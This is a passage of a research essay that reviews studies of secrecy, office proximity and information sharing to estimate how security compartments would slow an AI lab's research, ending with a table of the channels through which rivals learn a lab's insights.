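One study compared 505 older patents cited by inventions that were kept secret for more than three years with 1,244 patents whose follow-on inventions were not secret. The two groups were matched by patent class and year, and by the number of citations they had received before the secrecy orders. While the orders lasted, patents in the first group received an average of 1.35 fewer citations each, a shortfall equal to 41% of the average for the whole sample. When citations up to five years after publication were included, the shortfall was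 45%. A statistical model designed for count data gave lower estimates, 29% and 33% respectively.

These are large effects for one missing invention. They seem to come from secrecy itself, since secrecy orders that lasted less than a year made no measurable difference. Those orders ended before the patent office would have published the invention anyway. The shortfall also appeared among companies without defence contracts, which makes it less likely that the follow-on work had simply become secret too.

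Earlier publication speeds up people who build on earlier inventions, though by less than secrecy slows them. The American patent office used to keep applications secret until it granted a patent, which took about three and a half years on average in 2000. Under a change in the law, it now publishes most applications filed since November 29, 2000, after 18 months. Twenty-six Nobel laureates had opposed the change, warning that it would harm inventors and reduce the flow of new inventions.

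Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu (2022), in *Patent Publication and Innovation*, compared 316,563 US patents with European patents on the same inventions. The European office had always published applications after 18 months. After the US began doing the same, the US patents received 5.7% more citations over five years and 14.7% more over ten, relative to their European twins. They also received their first few citations 25 to 29% sooner, but this was measured from the application date, so part of that gain comes from earlier publication itself.

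The new law probably reduced duplication too. The most similar patents became about 2% less alike, perhaps because inventors avoided work that someone else had already done. More distant patents became more alike, by 12% at the middle of the range. This suggests that inventors borrowed more from each other, but it could be a drawback where a field needs variety. Contrary to the laureates' fears, firms whose patents were published 16 months earlier raised their research spending by about 4%.

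The 14.7% increase is probably an underestimate, because anyone could already read about these inventions in the European versions. When Hegde and colleagues instead used inventions with Japanese versions, which fewer Americans could read, the effect was larger.

### Who loses most?

Secrecy does less harm when people can learn about the work in some other way. De Rassenfosse and colleagues found no clear loss of citations from inventors within 500 kilometres, but a substantial loss from those further away. Nearby inventors presumably heard about the work through local contacts or were already tackling similar problems. A compartment would restrict learning more than distance does, because its rules also forbid the conversations through which neighbours learn.

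Secrecy may also hurt the best researchers more than their colleagues. When the First World War began, scientists in the Allied countries lost touch with those in the Central Powers. Journals arrived late, conferences excluded enemy scientists, and Allied scientists continued the separation after the war with a boycott. *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) measures the damage using the records of 8,734 university scientists.

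The share of citations to recent research from the enemy side fell by about 85%. Citations to the enemy's pre-war research did not fall in the same way, so scientists were probably unaware of the newer work rather than unwilling to cite the enemy. American biochemists had relied heavily on German research, while American biologists had relied mostly on work from the United States and Britain. The estimates imply that the biochemists' output fell by about a third relative to the biologists'.

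Access to the best work mattered most. Scientists who had depended on the top 1% of research from the other side lost at least twice as much output as those who had depended on the top 3%. In absolute terms, scientists who were more productive than average lost 5 to 15 times as many papers as the rest. Iaria and colleagues got similar results when they left out chemists, who did most of the weapons research. They also found that the affected scientists had not died in unusual numbers.

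A lab would put its best insights in its strictest compartments, so the average loss for ordinary inventions may understate the harm to its strongest researchers. However, the biochemists were cut off from more than a lab's researchers would be. They had lost touch with the country that led the world in their field, whereas a researcher outside one compartment still has the rest of the lab's work and everything that other people publish.

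Secrecy can also reduce inventors' motivation, even if they learn as much as before. Some US states let an employer stop a worker from joining a rival if the worker would inevitably use the employer's trade secrets there. *Trade secrets and innovation* (Contigiani, Hsu and Barankay, 2018) compared inventors in states that adopted this doctrine with inventors elsewhere.

Contigiani and colleagues found that stronger trade-secret protection reduced innovation, but found no evidence that inventors combined fewer ideas because they changed employers less often. Their results fit better with inventors having less reason to impress other employers. Firms also seemed to rely more on trade secrets and less on patents, which makes the result harder to interpret. Ouellette (2018), in *Contigiani, Barankay & Hsu on the Innovation Costs of Inevitable Disclosure Doctrine*, points out that the study measured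 innovation by patents weighted by their citations, so it didn't count inventions that firms kept secret.

Passing summaries between compartments would do little to prevent this kind of loss, because researchers still couldn't tell most colleagues what they had achieved. The lab could make up for some of the loss with pay and promotion, if the managers who decide these are allowed to see the work.

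### What citations miss

Patent citations are an imperfect record of who learned from whom. In the 1940s, patent examiners rather than inventors chose most of them, so a citation from that period shows that two inventions were closely related, not that the second inventor had read about the first. US patents have listed citations only since February 1947, so Gross could not count earlier patents that built on wartime inventions.

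Patent citations also omit much of what researchers tell each other, such as warnings about bad data and training tricks that a lab never patents. They don't show the time a team wastes when secrecy leads it to repeat a failed experiment.

Citation counts can also overstate the harm. An inventor who can't see one solution may find another that is just as good, without citing the hidden patent or those it built on. A minor improvement counts as much as a breakthrough, so losing 40% of citations does not mean losing 40% of progress. The evidence from the First World War avoids some of these problems because it counts scientists' own papers. Scientists cut off from leading foreign research also produced less Nobel-nominated work.

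### From rival firms to neighbouring teams

All of this evidence concerns knowledge passing between organisations or countries, whereas compartments block it within a single organisation. Gross and Hegde et al. both used firms' citations to their own patents as a check, because they expected information to keep flowing inside each firm.

The patent studies therefore probably understate the harm to a researcher who needs a hidden result. Colleagues at an AI lab work on the same models and can use each other's results within hours. In 1940 a rival firm had to wait more than two years to read an ordinary patent, so even without secrecy it would have learned of an invention late. Colleagues can also share code, explain their choices and describe what failed, and patents seldom contain all of that.

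But applying the studies' figures to all of a lab's research would overstate the harm. A secrecy order shut out nearly everyone and stopped most sales, while a compartment shuts out some colleagues, who may still get a summary, and lets the lab use the insight in its next model. Much of the follow-on innovation that patent secrecy prevented would have come from competitors, and a lab trying to stay ahead would welcome that loss even though it hurts society.

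This rough calculation adjusts for the smaller number of people affected. Well-drawn boundaries might cut 20% of working contacts. Suppose the same share of a lab's follow-on innovation depends on results from another compartment. If compartments prevented 29 to 45% of that work, the range de Rassenfosse and colleagues found for citations, the lab would lose 6 to 9% of its follow-on innovation. Boundaries drawn at random would cut about 90% of contacts, raising the loss to between 26 and 41%.

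Applying these figures to a lab assumes that colleagues rely on each other's work as rival firms rely on each other's patents. The true loss would be higher if colleagues rely on each other more than rivals do, and lower if summaries give colleagues most of what they need. Studies of people who share an employer or a building can test that reliance more directly.

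## How much does research gain from informal contact?

In the 1970s Thomas Allen, a management professor at MIT, asked engineers at several research laboratories which colleagues they talked to about technical matters, then measured how far apart they sat. *Combining organisational and physical location to manage knowledge dissemination* (Allen, Tomlin and Hauptman, 2008) describes the decline in regular contact with distance as an inverse square, so doubling the distance cuts the chance of contact to a quarter. A 20% chance of talking every week at five metres, for example, would fall to 5% at ten metres and just over 1% at 20. Allen's original curve flattened out at 25 to 30 metres, where regular contact was already rare, so a colleague at the far end of the corridor could be almost as remote as one in another building.

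The curve probably exaggerates the effect of distance, because managers tend to seat people together if they already work together. Allen and colleagues also warn that even close neighbours probably won't talk regularly unless they have another reason to. A compartment drawn around an existing team would therefore preserve most of the team's everyday contact.

Phones and email did not replace the conversations lost to distance. In 2007 Allen and the architect Gunter Henn reported that engineers used every means of communication less as distance grew, since people mostly call and write to colleagues they also see. Removing walls doesn't always increase face-to-face contact. Ethan Bernstein and Stephen Turban fitted staff at two corporate headquarters with sensors and found in 2018 that such contact fell by about 70% after a move to open-plan offices, while electronic messages increased.

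### Neighbours who couldn't choose each other

*Proximate (Co-)Working* (Roche, Oettl and Catalini, 2023) studied 251 start-ups that rented offices in one large American building between 2014 and 2017. Administrators filled vacant rooms from a waiting list, so firms had little say in who their neighbours were. This helped separate the effect of distance from the effect of choosing one's neighbours. The paper tracked the software behind each firm's website and recorded when a firm adopted a tool that another firm in the building already used.

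A firm was 2.5 percentage points more likely to adopt a tool from a firm within 20 metres than from one further away on the same floor. Beyond 20 metres, firms on the same floor had no more influence than firms on a different one. If the route between two offices passed through a kitchen or another shared area, the range increased to about 30 metres. Neighbours mattered most when a firm had many tools to choose from or was buying a kind of tool it had never used, and made no detectable difference when there were few options. This suggests that neighbours were passing on experience that would have been hard to get from a web search.

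Firms learned most from neighbours who were unlike them, provided they also socialized. Roche and colleagues measured socializing by attendance at the building's Friday lunches. This finding suggests a problem for a compartmentalized lab, because boundaries that follow existing teams separate the people who differ most. However, adopting a neighbour's web software is very different from inventing something, and the researchers didn't test whether each adopted tool was an improvement.

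### Finding someone to work with

The best experiment on new research partnerships, reported in *A Field Experiment on Search Costs and the Formation of Scientific Collaborations*, took place at Harvard Medical School in early 2012. Boudreau, Brady and colleagues worked with administrators who were offering $800,000 in grants for new uses of medical imaging. Applicants had to attend one of three evening events. The organizers randomly divided the 402 participants among rooms of about 30 to 40 people, where they spent 90 minutes explaining their ideas to each other beside posters. Applications were due about a month later.

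Pairs who had shared a room applied together 0.28% of the time, against 0.16% for pairs who had been in different rooms on the same night. That 75% increase is about a third of the effect of working in the same hospital. But partnerships were rare. Only 19 pairs from shared rooms applied together, and chance alone would have produced about 11. In the simplest version of the analysis, the result is significant only at the 10% level, so the true effect could be much smaller.

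Every participant also received a booklet with everyone's poster and contact details, so the extra partnerships came from meeting people rather than from reading short summaries. Under RAND's levels 2 to 5, Dr. Chen gets a summary from the training team but has much less chance to talk to the people who wrote it.

Boudreau and colleagues counted joint applications, which might not have led to any joint work. In a related experiment on 15,817 pairs of scientists at a medical symposium, Jacqueline Lane and her colleagues used electronic badges to record who met, then followed the scientists' papers for six years. Scientists who met and had some interests in common wrote 1.2 more papers together, but those from the same field cited each other less, perhaps because they were competitors. Boudreau and colleagues had also found a stronger effect for pairs in the same clinical area. Start-ups learned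 most from dissimilar neighbours, but a joint project needs more common ground than a software recommendation. For an AI lab, the most valuable chance meetings may be between teams working on related problems, such as data and training.

#### When the saloons closed

Michael Andrews, an economist at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, studied what happened when inventors lost their usual meeting places. Skilled workers from different firms discussed their work in saloons, some of which had names like "Mechanics' Exchange". Many American states banned alcohol before national Prohibition began in 1920. A state ban closed the saloons in counties that had allowed them but changed little in counties that had already banned them.

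In a 2023 summary for the Cato Institute, Andrews reports that patenting fell by 13 to 35% in counties that lost their saloons, relative to counties that already had none. Patenting recovered within five or six years as people found other places to meet. Women, who had generally been kept out of saloons, patented about as much as before. The decline was larger in counties with more bartenders per head and smaller where people could meet in barbershops and similar places instead. Patenting did not fall in states where voters rejected a ban, which makes it less likely that changing attitudes to drink caused the decline.

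The size of the effect is uncertain. *Bar Talk* (Andrews 2021), an earlier draft, put the fall at only 8 to 18%. The two versions also disagree about partnerships. In the draft, established inventors became less likely to work with their old partners and relatively more likely to work with new ones, but in the later summary they kept their old partners and struggled to find new ones. The later version is closer to the expected effect of compartments, but the disagreement makes it weak support.

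A lab may not recover in the same way. Inventors could move their conversations to a restaurant or a speakeasy, but staff at level 5 are not allowed to discuss protected work outside approved areas. A lab that took five years to adapt would also have lost most of the value of its insights by then.

#### Microsoft goes home

The shift to remote work in 2020 similarly reduced contact between groups. Longqi Yang and colleagues analysed the emails, messages, calls and meetings of about 61,000 Microsoft employees in the United States from December 2019 to June 2020. They used staff who already worked remotely as a comparison group to separate the effect of remote work from other effects of the pandemic. Scimex's *How has working from home changed the workplace?* reports that collaboration became more siloed and that employees spent less time communicating in real time. The share of collaboration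 time that employees spent with people in other groups fell by about a quarter.

Researchers lost touch in the same way when MIT closed its campus. Daniel Carmody and colleagues found in 2022 that the university's email network lost more than 4,800 weak ties over 18 months. Weak ties link distant parts of the network, and people tend to hear about unfamiliar work through them. Some of the ties returned when staff came back part-time.

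Neither study measured whether innovation suffered. But contact between groups at Microsoft fell by a quarter even though staff could still message anyone. A strict compartment would remove nearly all such contact, including messages.

### Do people have better ideas in person?

Melanie Brucks and Jonathan Levav randomly paired 1,490 people at a telecommunications equipment company's sites in five countries. Some pairs met face to face and others by video, and the researchers asked each pair to think of new products and submit one. The face-to-face pairs produced more ideas and more creative ones, according to Nature Asia. In a laboratory version, video pairs had about 15% fewer creative ideas. Eye-tracking suggested this was because people on a video call look mostly at the screen, and this narrower visual focus may also narrow their thinking.

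But the final idea the video pairs chose was just as good, according to Scientific American. Extra ideas are therefore worth less to a group that can pursue only one or two, such as an AI lab short of chips.

The evidence on ideas from everyday work is also mixed. In a 2024 study, Michael Gibbs, Friederike Mengel and Christoph Siemroth examined suggestions from more than 48,000 employees of an Indian technology company. When employees worked from home, they submitted as many ideas as before, but of lower quality. When they later moved to hybrid work, they submitted fewer ideas, especially in teams whose members came in on different days.

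#### Breakthroughs at a distance

*Remote Collaboration Fuses Fewer Breakthrough Ideas* (Lin, Frey and Wu, 2022), the largest study of scientific work, examined 20 million papers and four million patents. It classed a paper as disruptive if later researchers mostly cited it without also citing the work it built on. By this measure, the 1953 paper on the structure of DNA is among the most disruptive, while the 2001 paper on the human genome mainly develops earlier work.

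Among papers whose authors all worked in one city, 28% were disruptive, compared with 22% when the authors were more than 600 kilometres apart. For patents, the share fell from 67% to 55%. Most of the difference reflects who works at a distance and what they work on. After the researchers adjusted for team size, field, period, the individual authors and several other factors, the share fell only from 20.4% to 19.5% for papers and from 58.2% to 56.5% for patents, a relative drop of about 3 to 4%. Although they were less often disruptive, papers by distant teams received more citations on average.

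Lin and colleagues also analyzed statements in 89,575 papers about what each author had done. The same scientists helped conceive the research 63% of the time when they worked with people in their own city, but only 51% when they worked at a distance. They were about equally likely to perform experiments either way. Distance seems to interfere most with the early stage of a project, when people are still working out the idea and would find it hard to write down. Requests sent through a transfer office would be of little use at that stage.

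#### An AI colleague

A 2025 experiment raises the possibility that AI can replace some of this contact. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues had 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble work on real product problems, either alone or in pairs, with or without an AI assistant. People working alone with AI produced solutions about as good as those from pairs without it. The assistant also helped people think outside their own specialities. Without it, research staff proposed mostly technical solutions and commercial staff mostly commercial ones, but this difference largely disappeared when they used AI.

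The assistants were GPT-4-generation models, so current models should do better. In a compartmentalized lab, an assistant could explain the general principles of another team's field to Dr. Chen, which might replace many routine conversations. It couldn't tell her about unpublished results in ALPINE, because a strict lab wouldn't give it access to them.

### Learning from better colleagues

Informal contact also spreads skill. *Workplace Knowledge Flows*, by Sandvik, Saouma and colleagues, describes an experiment at an American call centre that sold television, phone and internet packages. The firm assigned calls at random, so everyone had the same opportunities, but a salesperson at the 75th percentile still brought in about 70% more revenue per call than one at the 25th. For four weeks in 2017, the researchers randomly paired more than 650 salespeople. In one group, partners filled in worksheets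 together about their hardest calls and then discussed them over a free lunch. In another, pairs could earn prizes for raising their joint sales. A third group got both, and a fourth got neither.

In the published version of *Workplace Knowledge Flows*, staff who held the structured conversations increased their sales by more than 15% on average, and the gain lasted at least 20 weeks after the experiment ended. Prizes alone raised sales only while they were on offer. People improved most when their partner was a strong performer, which suggests they were learning techniques, not just trying harder.

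The salespeople already knew who the best sellers were and expected them to help if asked, but still didn't ask. One described an "intimidation factor". Sandvik concluded, in Tulane University's *Is working remotely an obstacle to knowledge exchange?*, that shared spaces aren't always enough and that managers have to bring people together deliberately. If people hesitate to ask a colleague across the room, they will presumably hesitate more when the question needs a manager's approval and leaves a record. A lab can partly remedy this, at little risk, by scheduling such conversations within each compartment.

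AI research is less repetitive than selling phone packages, so we shouldn't expect a 15% gain there. Software engineering is a closer match. In a 2023 working paper, *The Power of Proximity to Coworkers*, Natalia Emanuel, Emma Harrington and Amanda Pallais studied engineers at a large American company whose main campus had two buildings several blocks apart. Engineers who sat in the same building as their whole team received 22% more written comments on their code than engineers with a teammate elsewhere. Most of that advantage disappeared when the offices closed in 2020 and everyone worked from home, which is good evidence that sitting together had caused it.

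The comments were online and could have been written from anywhere, but sitting together apparently made people more willing to give and ask for them. Having even one distant teammate reduced feedback among those who still sat together, perhaps because the team moved its meetings online. If a clearance delay put one member of a team in another building, the rest might also give each other less feedback.

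Junior scientists also appear to lose more from distance than senior ones. Lin and colleagues found that two authors in the same city had about a 34% chance of having conceived the research together, however much their citation records differed. For authors in different cities, the chance was 33% if their records were similar but 23% if one had 10,000 times as many citations as the other. Distant juniors therefore more often carried out work that someone else had thought of. Some of this difference may reflect the kinds of projects that students do with their own supervisors.

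### Routine work

Informal contact does little for routine output and sometimes reduces it. Emanuel and her colleagues found that engineers who sat with their teams wrote less code, especially senior engineers, who spent time giving others feedback. That feedback later helped the junior engineers' careers, so a manager who looked only at this month's code would undervalue it.

Nicholas Bloom, Ruobing Han and James Liang tested hybrid work with 1,612 employees of the Chinese travel company Trip.com, in an experiment published in 2024. Employees allowed to work from home two days a week did as well in performance reviews over the next two years as those who weren't, and the engineers among them wrote as much code. They were also a third less likely to quit. Everyone still came in at least three days a week, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if colleagues never met. It does suggest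 that level 4 and 5 rules against working from home could drive people away without making them more productive.

### Inside and outside the compartment

A compartment would leave much of this informal contact intact. If ALPINE's members sit together, they can still come up with ideas at a whiteboard and comment on each other's code, and new recruits can learn from senior colleagues. A lockdown that moved a scattered team into one secure building might improve its internal contact. The losses found in the studies of video calls and engineers' feedback therefore mostly don't apply, except where a boundary splits a team or a delayed clearance keeps somebody out.

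The lab mainly gives up contact between teams, so the Harvard, start-up, saloon and Microsoft studies are the most relevant.

Compartments may also limit how much junior researchers learn. If only senior researchers can enter the most valuable compartments, juniors miss the chance to work with them on the lab's best ideas. A lab could admit a few juniors to each of these compartments, but this would somewhat increase the risk of a leak.

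Many researchers in an open lab already work far apart. If Allen's curve applied to them exactly, most pairs more than 30 metres apart would hardly talk, so putting them in separate compartments would make little difference to regular conversation. But they can still attend the same seminar, search the same documents or follow each other's experiments online, and strict compartments would stop all of these.

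### Perhaps 3 to 15%

A cautious estimate is that losing informal contact between teams would reduce a lab's research output by 3 to 15%, if the compartments follow existing teams and each team stays together. The 3% comes from Lin and colleagues' comparison of nearby and distant teams, after adjusting for other differences. The 15% is slightly above the low end of Andrews's 2023 range for the effect of closing saloons. Andrews's higher figures seem too large for a lab, because many early twentieth-century inventors had few other ways to hear about work outside their firm, whereas a researcher in a compartment still has talented colleagues there and can read published research from outside.

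Over a year, 3% amounts to 11 days of research and 15% to about eight weeks. Aschenbrenner's assumed slowdown of 10% falls within this range, but his figure covers the entire lockdown, while the range leaves out approvals, clearances and departures. Adding the range to the estimate of 6 to 9% from patent citations would double-count ideas that never reach another team.

This range is a judgment, and the true figure could fall outside it. The researchers counted grant applications, web tools, sales, patents and citations. None of them measured AI progress, and gains in what they counted don't convert neatly into better models.

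These studies also covered distance or lost meeting places, and nobody in them risked dismissal for talking. AI researchers constantly share code and results, which may make chance meetings less important to them than to doctors at separate hospitals.

A lab could get a better figure without sharing secrets more widely. It could randomly pair researchers who already have access to the same material but rarely talk, schedule a weekly conversation for half of the pairs, and compare how often the two groups start joint experiments or abandon bad ones early. This would measure the value of adding contact, which may differ from the harm of removing it, but the results would at least come from AI researchers.

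## Can less communication improve research?

The workplace studies mostly found that people gain from contact, but some simulations and experiments suggest that less contact can help. If everyone sees the first promising result, they may all start working on it, leaving nobody to develop an idea that looked worse at first but would have turned out better. The Soviet hydrogen bomb may be an example, since the design the Soviets tested first came from the group that hadn't seen the one Fuchs stole. This argument differs from Groves's claim that compartments kept people on task, because people can stay on task and still all choose the same approach.

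### Settling too early

In 2007 David Lazer and Allan Friedman simulated 100 agents trying to solve the same problem. A solution consisted of 20 yes-or-no choices, which allowed about a million combinations, each with a score. The choices affected one another, so a change that improved one combination could worsen another. An agent could therefore get stuck with a solution that no single change would improve, even though a very different one would score much higher. Researchers picture such a problem as a rugged landscape, where height represents the score and a stuck agent is at the top of a low hill.

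In each round, every agent compared its solution with those of the agents it was connected to. If one of theirs was better, it copied that solution. Otherwise it changed one of its choices at random and kept the change if it raised its score. In some runs every agent was connected to all the others, while in others the agents were arranged in a line and connected only to their immediate neighbours.

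Suppose one agent starts with a score of 60 on a hill with a peak of 70, and another starts with 40 on a hill with a peak of 95. If they can see each other's solutions, the second agent copies the first immediately and nobody climbs the higher hill. If they are far apart in a line, the first agent's solution takes many rounds to reach the second. By then the second agent may have climbed to 75 and have no reason to copy it.

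The fully connected agents did better at first, but the agents connected in a line ended up with better solutions. A lab that needs an answer quickly might therefore prefer full sharing.

Lazer and Friedman's agents could only copy each other or tinker alone, whereas colleagues also help each other think. Akçakır, Lang and Lamberson (2025), in *Copy or collaborate?*, show that when a group only copies, its best solution is often worse than the best its members would have found separately. In their simulation, each of 16 agents had a skill that revealed some solutions the others would miss. Agents who collaborated asked their neighbours, in effect, what they would try next in the same position. A line of agents did better than a fully connected group when agents only copied, as in Lazer and Friedman's simulation. The fully connected group did better when agents only collaborated, or when they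 collaborated for as little as one round out of ten before they started copying.

This is a bad sign for the summaries that RAND's plan would pass between compartments. Dr. Chen could use the training team's result from a summary, but nobody on that team could look at her problem and suggest what to try. Researchers who share only summaries would therefore be doing something closer to copying, and would lose most of the collaboration.

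### A run of bad luck

Sharing can also spread a misleading result. The philosopher Kevin Zollman (2007) simulated scientists choosing between two theories, much like doctors choosing between two drugs. The doctors know that the old drug works for 50% of patients. The new one works for 50.1%, but the doctors think it might work for only 49.9%. Each doctor starts with a random degree of confidence in the new drug and prescribes whichever drug seems better. After each round, the doctors update their beliefs using their own results and those of the colleagues they are connected to.

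A few patients may do badly on the new drug by chance. If every doctor sees those results, they may all go back to the old drug and never collect the data that would reveal their mistake. If the doctors are arranged in a ring and each hears from only two others, some will probably keep prescribing the new drug long enough to show that it is better. Zollman found that groups with fewer connections were slower to agree but more likely to be right.

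This advantage disappears under many other conditions. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) repeated the simulation with groups of four to 100 researchers, success rates for the new drug from 50.1% to 70%, and between one and 6,000 trials per researcher in each round. The study ran each combination of settings at least 10,000 times. Fewer connections helped only when there were few researchers, each collected little data at a time, and the two options were almost equally good; otherwise they slowed learning.

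Zollman's original numbers make the problem extremely hard. At a success rate of 50.1%, it takes about a million patients for the difference from 50% to reach twice the typical random error. At 55%, it takes about 400.

Some AI research does resemble the hard case, because a lab may have only a few people and a few expensive training runs to detect a small improvement. The doctors in Zollman's model had no manager, and they stopped testing a drug once they no longer believed in it. A lab manager can tell one team to keep testing an unpopular method until there is enough data to judge it, which is simpler than keeping people ignorant.

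In a 2010 paper, Zollman studied *transient diversity*, meaning disagreement that lasts for a while and then ends. He found that stubbornness among researchers could protect a good idea in the same way as limited communication. Combining the two worked worse than either alone because the disagreement lasted too long. A compartment whose members are very confident in their own method could have this problem.

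### Experiments with people

Winter Mason and Duncan Watts tested the idea on people in *Collaborative learning in networks* (2012) and found the opposite of what Lazer and Friedman had. In 256 online experiments, groups of 16 searched a map for the spot with the highest hidden payoff, and they did better when their network spread information quickly. However, each player saw the results of only three others in every network, so the experiments didn't test what happens when everyone sees everyone else's results.

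Derex and Boyd (2016), in *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*, did test that. They divided 144 students into groups of six and asked them to develop a remedy for an imaginary virus by combining three ingredients at a time. Certain combinations unlocked new ingredients along two separate lines of discovery. To get past the third discovery on either line, a group had to combine it with the third discovery on the other.

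In the 12 fully connected groups, all six players saw each other's results after each of the 72 turns. In the 12 partly connected groups, players worked in three isolated pairs for the first 36 turns, then visited other pairs for three turns at a time. Seven of the partly connected groups made both of the discoveries they needed to combine, but none of the fully connected groups did. The fully connected groups were ahead until the visits began, but their players had all followed whichever line gave good results first, and on average these groups had found their best remedy by turn 35.

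Derex and Boyd attribute the conflict between their results and Mason and Watts's to the type of problem. On the map, a player stuck in a poor spot could jump anywhere, but in the remedy game each discovery depended on earlier ones, so switching to a different line of discoveries meant accepting lower scores for a while. AI research includes both kinds of problem. A researcher can quickly try a different setting, but a new model design may need months of tuning before it can compete with the old one.

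Derex and Boyd designed their task to require combining two lines of work, so their result shows that separation can help when such a combination exists, but doesn't show how often one exists. The players also weren't allowed to talk, so a fully connected group couldn't agree to put three people on each line. Colleagues in an open lab can agree to divide the work that way in a short meeting.

#### Data scientists

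*Impact of network structure on collective learning* (Brackbill and Centola, 2020) describes the experiment closest to AI research. In it, 180 people with statistical training built models to make predictions from complex data, such as a large company's weekly sales. Participants chose which of 14 variables to include, so there were 16,384 possible models. Over 15 rounds, they could add or remove one variable at a time or copy someone else's model. In each of eight trials, one group shared the best models among all its members, while in the other group each person saw only four neighbours' models.

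The fully connected groups were well ahead after the first round, but the less connected groups finished with a better model in all eight trials. If the networks made no difference, one type would win all eight only about once in 128 such experiments. The less connected groups found the best possible model in four trials, and the fully connected groups never did.

But the rules closely followed Lazer and Friedman's assumptions. Participants couldn't discuss their models, and if a change made a model worse, the software restored the previous version. A real data scientist would often keep a worse version for a few days to see whether a second change fixed it. Brackbill and Centola acknowledge that studies relaxing such assumptions have produced conflicting results.

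#### Every third round

In *How intermittent breaks in interaction improve collective intelligence* (2018), Bernstein, Shore and Lazer varied how often people could see each other's work. Groups of three had 17 attempts to find the shortest route through 25 cities on a map. Some players saw their partners' latest routes before every new attempt, some saw them every third round, and some never did. In a second set of trials, players could also reload their own best route with one click.

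| Contact with partners | Trials in which someone found the shortest route | The same, when players could reload their best route |
|---|---|---|
| Every round | 33.3% | 39.1% |
| Every third round | 48.3% | 39.3% |
| Never | 44.1% | 38.1% |

Without the reload button, occasional contact combined the advantages of working alone and constant contact. Groups in occasional contact found the shortest route about as often as people working alone, and their average route was as good as that of groups in constant contact. Even the leading player in a group improved after seeing the others' worse routes, because those routes contained good stretches that the leader had missed.

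The reload button removed nearly all of this advantage. Players kept returning to their best route instead of trying new ones, so they had less to learn from each other when contact resumed. AI researchers routinely save their code, settings and best results, so they normally have something like the reload button. Separating them might therefore produce less variety than it did among players who had to redraw their route each time.

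### The disclosure contest

People in these games spent at most a few minutes on each attempt. Boudreau and Lakhani (2015), in *"Open" disclosure of innovations, incentives and follow-on reuse*, studied programmers who worked on a real computational biology problem for two weeks. They ran the contest on TopCoder, a website for programming competitions, with $18,000 in prizes. An earlier version of the paper, *Cumulative Innovation & Open Disclosure of Intermediate Results* (2013), reports 733 participants. The researchers matched participants by skill and randomly assigned them to different disclosure rules. Under one rule, participants could see and reuse each other's solutions during the contest. Under another, solutions stayed secret until the end.

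Secrecy attracted more entrants, who worked harder and tried a wider range of approaches. But much of their effort went into approaches that worked poorly, and participants did better on average when they could see each other's solutions. With early disclosure, scores rose steadily and participants converged on the best methods. Innovation Growth Lab, which collects trials of innovation policy, concludes that early disclosure is probably more useful when an effective approach already exists, and late disclosure when nobody has found one.

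The contest probably exaggerates one benefit of secrecy for a lab. Contestants have less reason to enter if a rival can take their work and win the prize with it, but a lab's researchers get their salaries either way. The gain in variety is more relevant to a lab, but in this contest it didn't make up for the wasted work.

That balance could be different in a search for a wholly new method. A lab can often use just the best solution it finds, so 19 failures and one breakthrough may be worth more than 20 decent results. But a lab short of computing power can't use much of it on failed attempts, and most of its research improves models that already work, where early disclosure has the advantage.

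### Walls that come down

The separated groups in these experiments did well because the separation was partial or temporary. In the remedy game, each pair sent out two visitors and received two, with each visit lasting three turns, which was enough to combine the two lines of discovery. Without these visits, one pair would have had to make both sets of discoveries alone, which no fully connected group of six managed. *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture*, a review of research on how groups build up knowledge, notes that too many connections can reduce variety and too few can prevent such combinations.

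Security compartments rule out brief visits in which someone joins another team, learns what it has found and brings that knowledge back to their own team. RAND's level 5 is meant to prevent this kind of sharing. Without the visits, teams may be late to combine their work in useful ways, as happened with thermal diffusion at Oak Ridge.

Most compartments also separate people who are working on different problems. Chen's data team had no training approach of its own to abandon in favor of ALPINE's, so keeping the recipe from her team doesn't preserve a variety of approaches. These experiments therefore give little reason to lower the estimate that losing contact between teams would reduce output by 3 to 15%.

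Everyone inside a compartment may talk to the same few colleagues. Shore, Bernstein and Lazer (2015), in *Facts and Figuring*, ran an experiment with networks of 16 people and found that tightly knit clusters led members to gather more varied information but to develop less varied theories. A compartment could therefore cut its members off from outside ideas and still leave them all pursuing the same idea.

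A lab could benefit from separation by having several teams work on the same problem independently and then combine their results. Suppose 15 people are cleared to work on making large training runs more stable. The lab divides them into three teams of five, which spend six weeks testing different ideas on small models without seeing each other's results. Then all 15 compare everything, including their failures, and decide what to put into the next large run. The teams are separated from each other for only six weeks, while the rest of the lab remains excluded, as a security team would want.

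If each of three teams has an independent 40% chance of finding a good method, the chance that at least one succeeds is 78%. If they all adopt the same idea in the first week, their chance may stay much closer to 40%, although they will probably develop that idea faster. The advantage depends on the teams trying different things. In three of the five partly connected groups that failed in the remedy game, all three pairs had happened to follow the same line. A manager can prevent this by assigning each team a different approach, and if the teams would stick to their assignments even while communicating, they don't need to be separated.

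The lab should merge the teams before the large experiments begin. Three small experiments use little computing power, but three large ones could use up what other projects need. The lab should also set the merger date in advance, because otherwise a security team will have little reason to open compartments that haven't leaked.

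## Which leaks would compartments stop?

A compartment can stop a leak only if the insight would otherwise pass through someone or something that the compartment shuts out. Rivals also learn from papers, products on sale and their own experiments, which separation inside the lab does not affect. The table gives a rough judgment of how much each part of a lockdown would reduce what rivals learn through each channel.

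| How a rival learns | Compartments | Clearances | Secure buildings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publications | Little, if the lab already reviews papers | None | None |
| Products that reveal what is possible | None | None | None |
| Distillation | Almost none | None | None |
| Departing staff | Large | Small | Small; they stop files, not memories |
| Casual talk | Large | Small | Moderate |
| Hacking | Moderate | Small | Large, if the computers are offline |
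| Recruited insiders | Large | Moderate | Small |
| Independent rediscovery | None | None | None |

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 routes by which an attacker could steal an insight, in nine categories. Nine involve physical access to equipment or premises, and another nine surveillance or unusual ways into a network. Only seven work mainly through people: bribery, extortion, seduction, planting a job candidate, gaining leverage over the whole company, exploiting former employees, and drawing secrets out of staff in conversation. The experts at the RAND workshop still considered human sources the main concern, so the number of routes in a category doesn't reliably indicate how dangerous it is.

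The list covers only unauthorized ways of getting an insight. A lab that somehow blocked all 44 would still reveal information by selling its models, and its rivals would still make their own discoveries.

### What the product gives away

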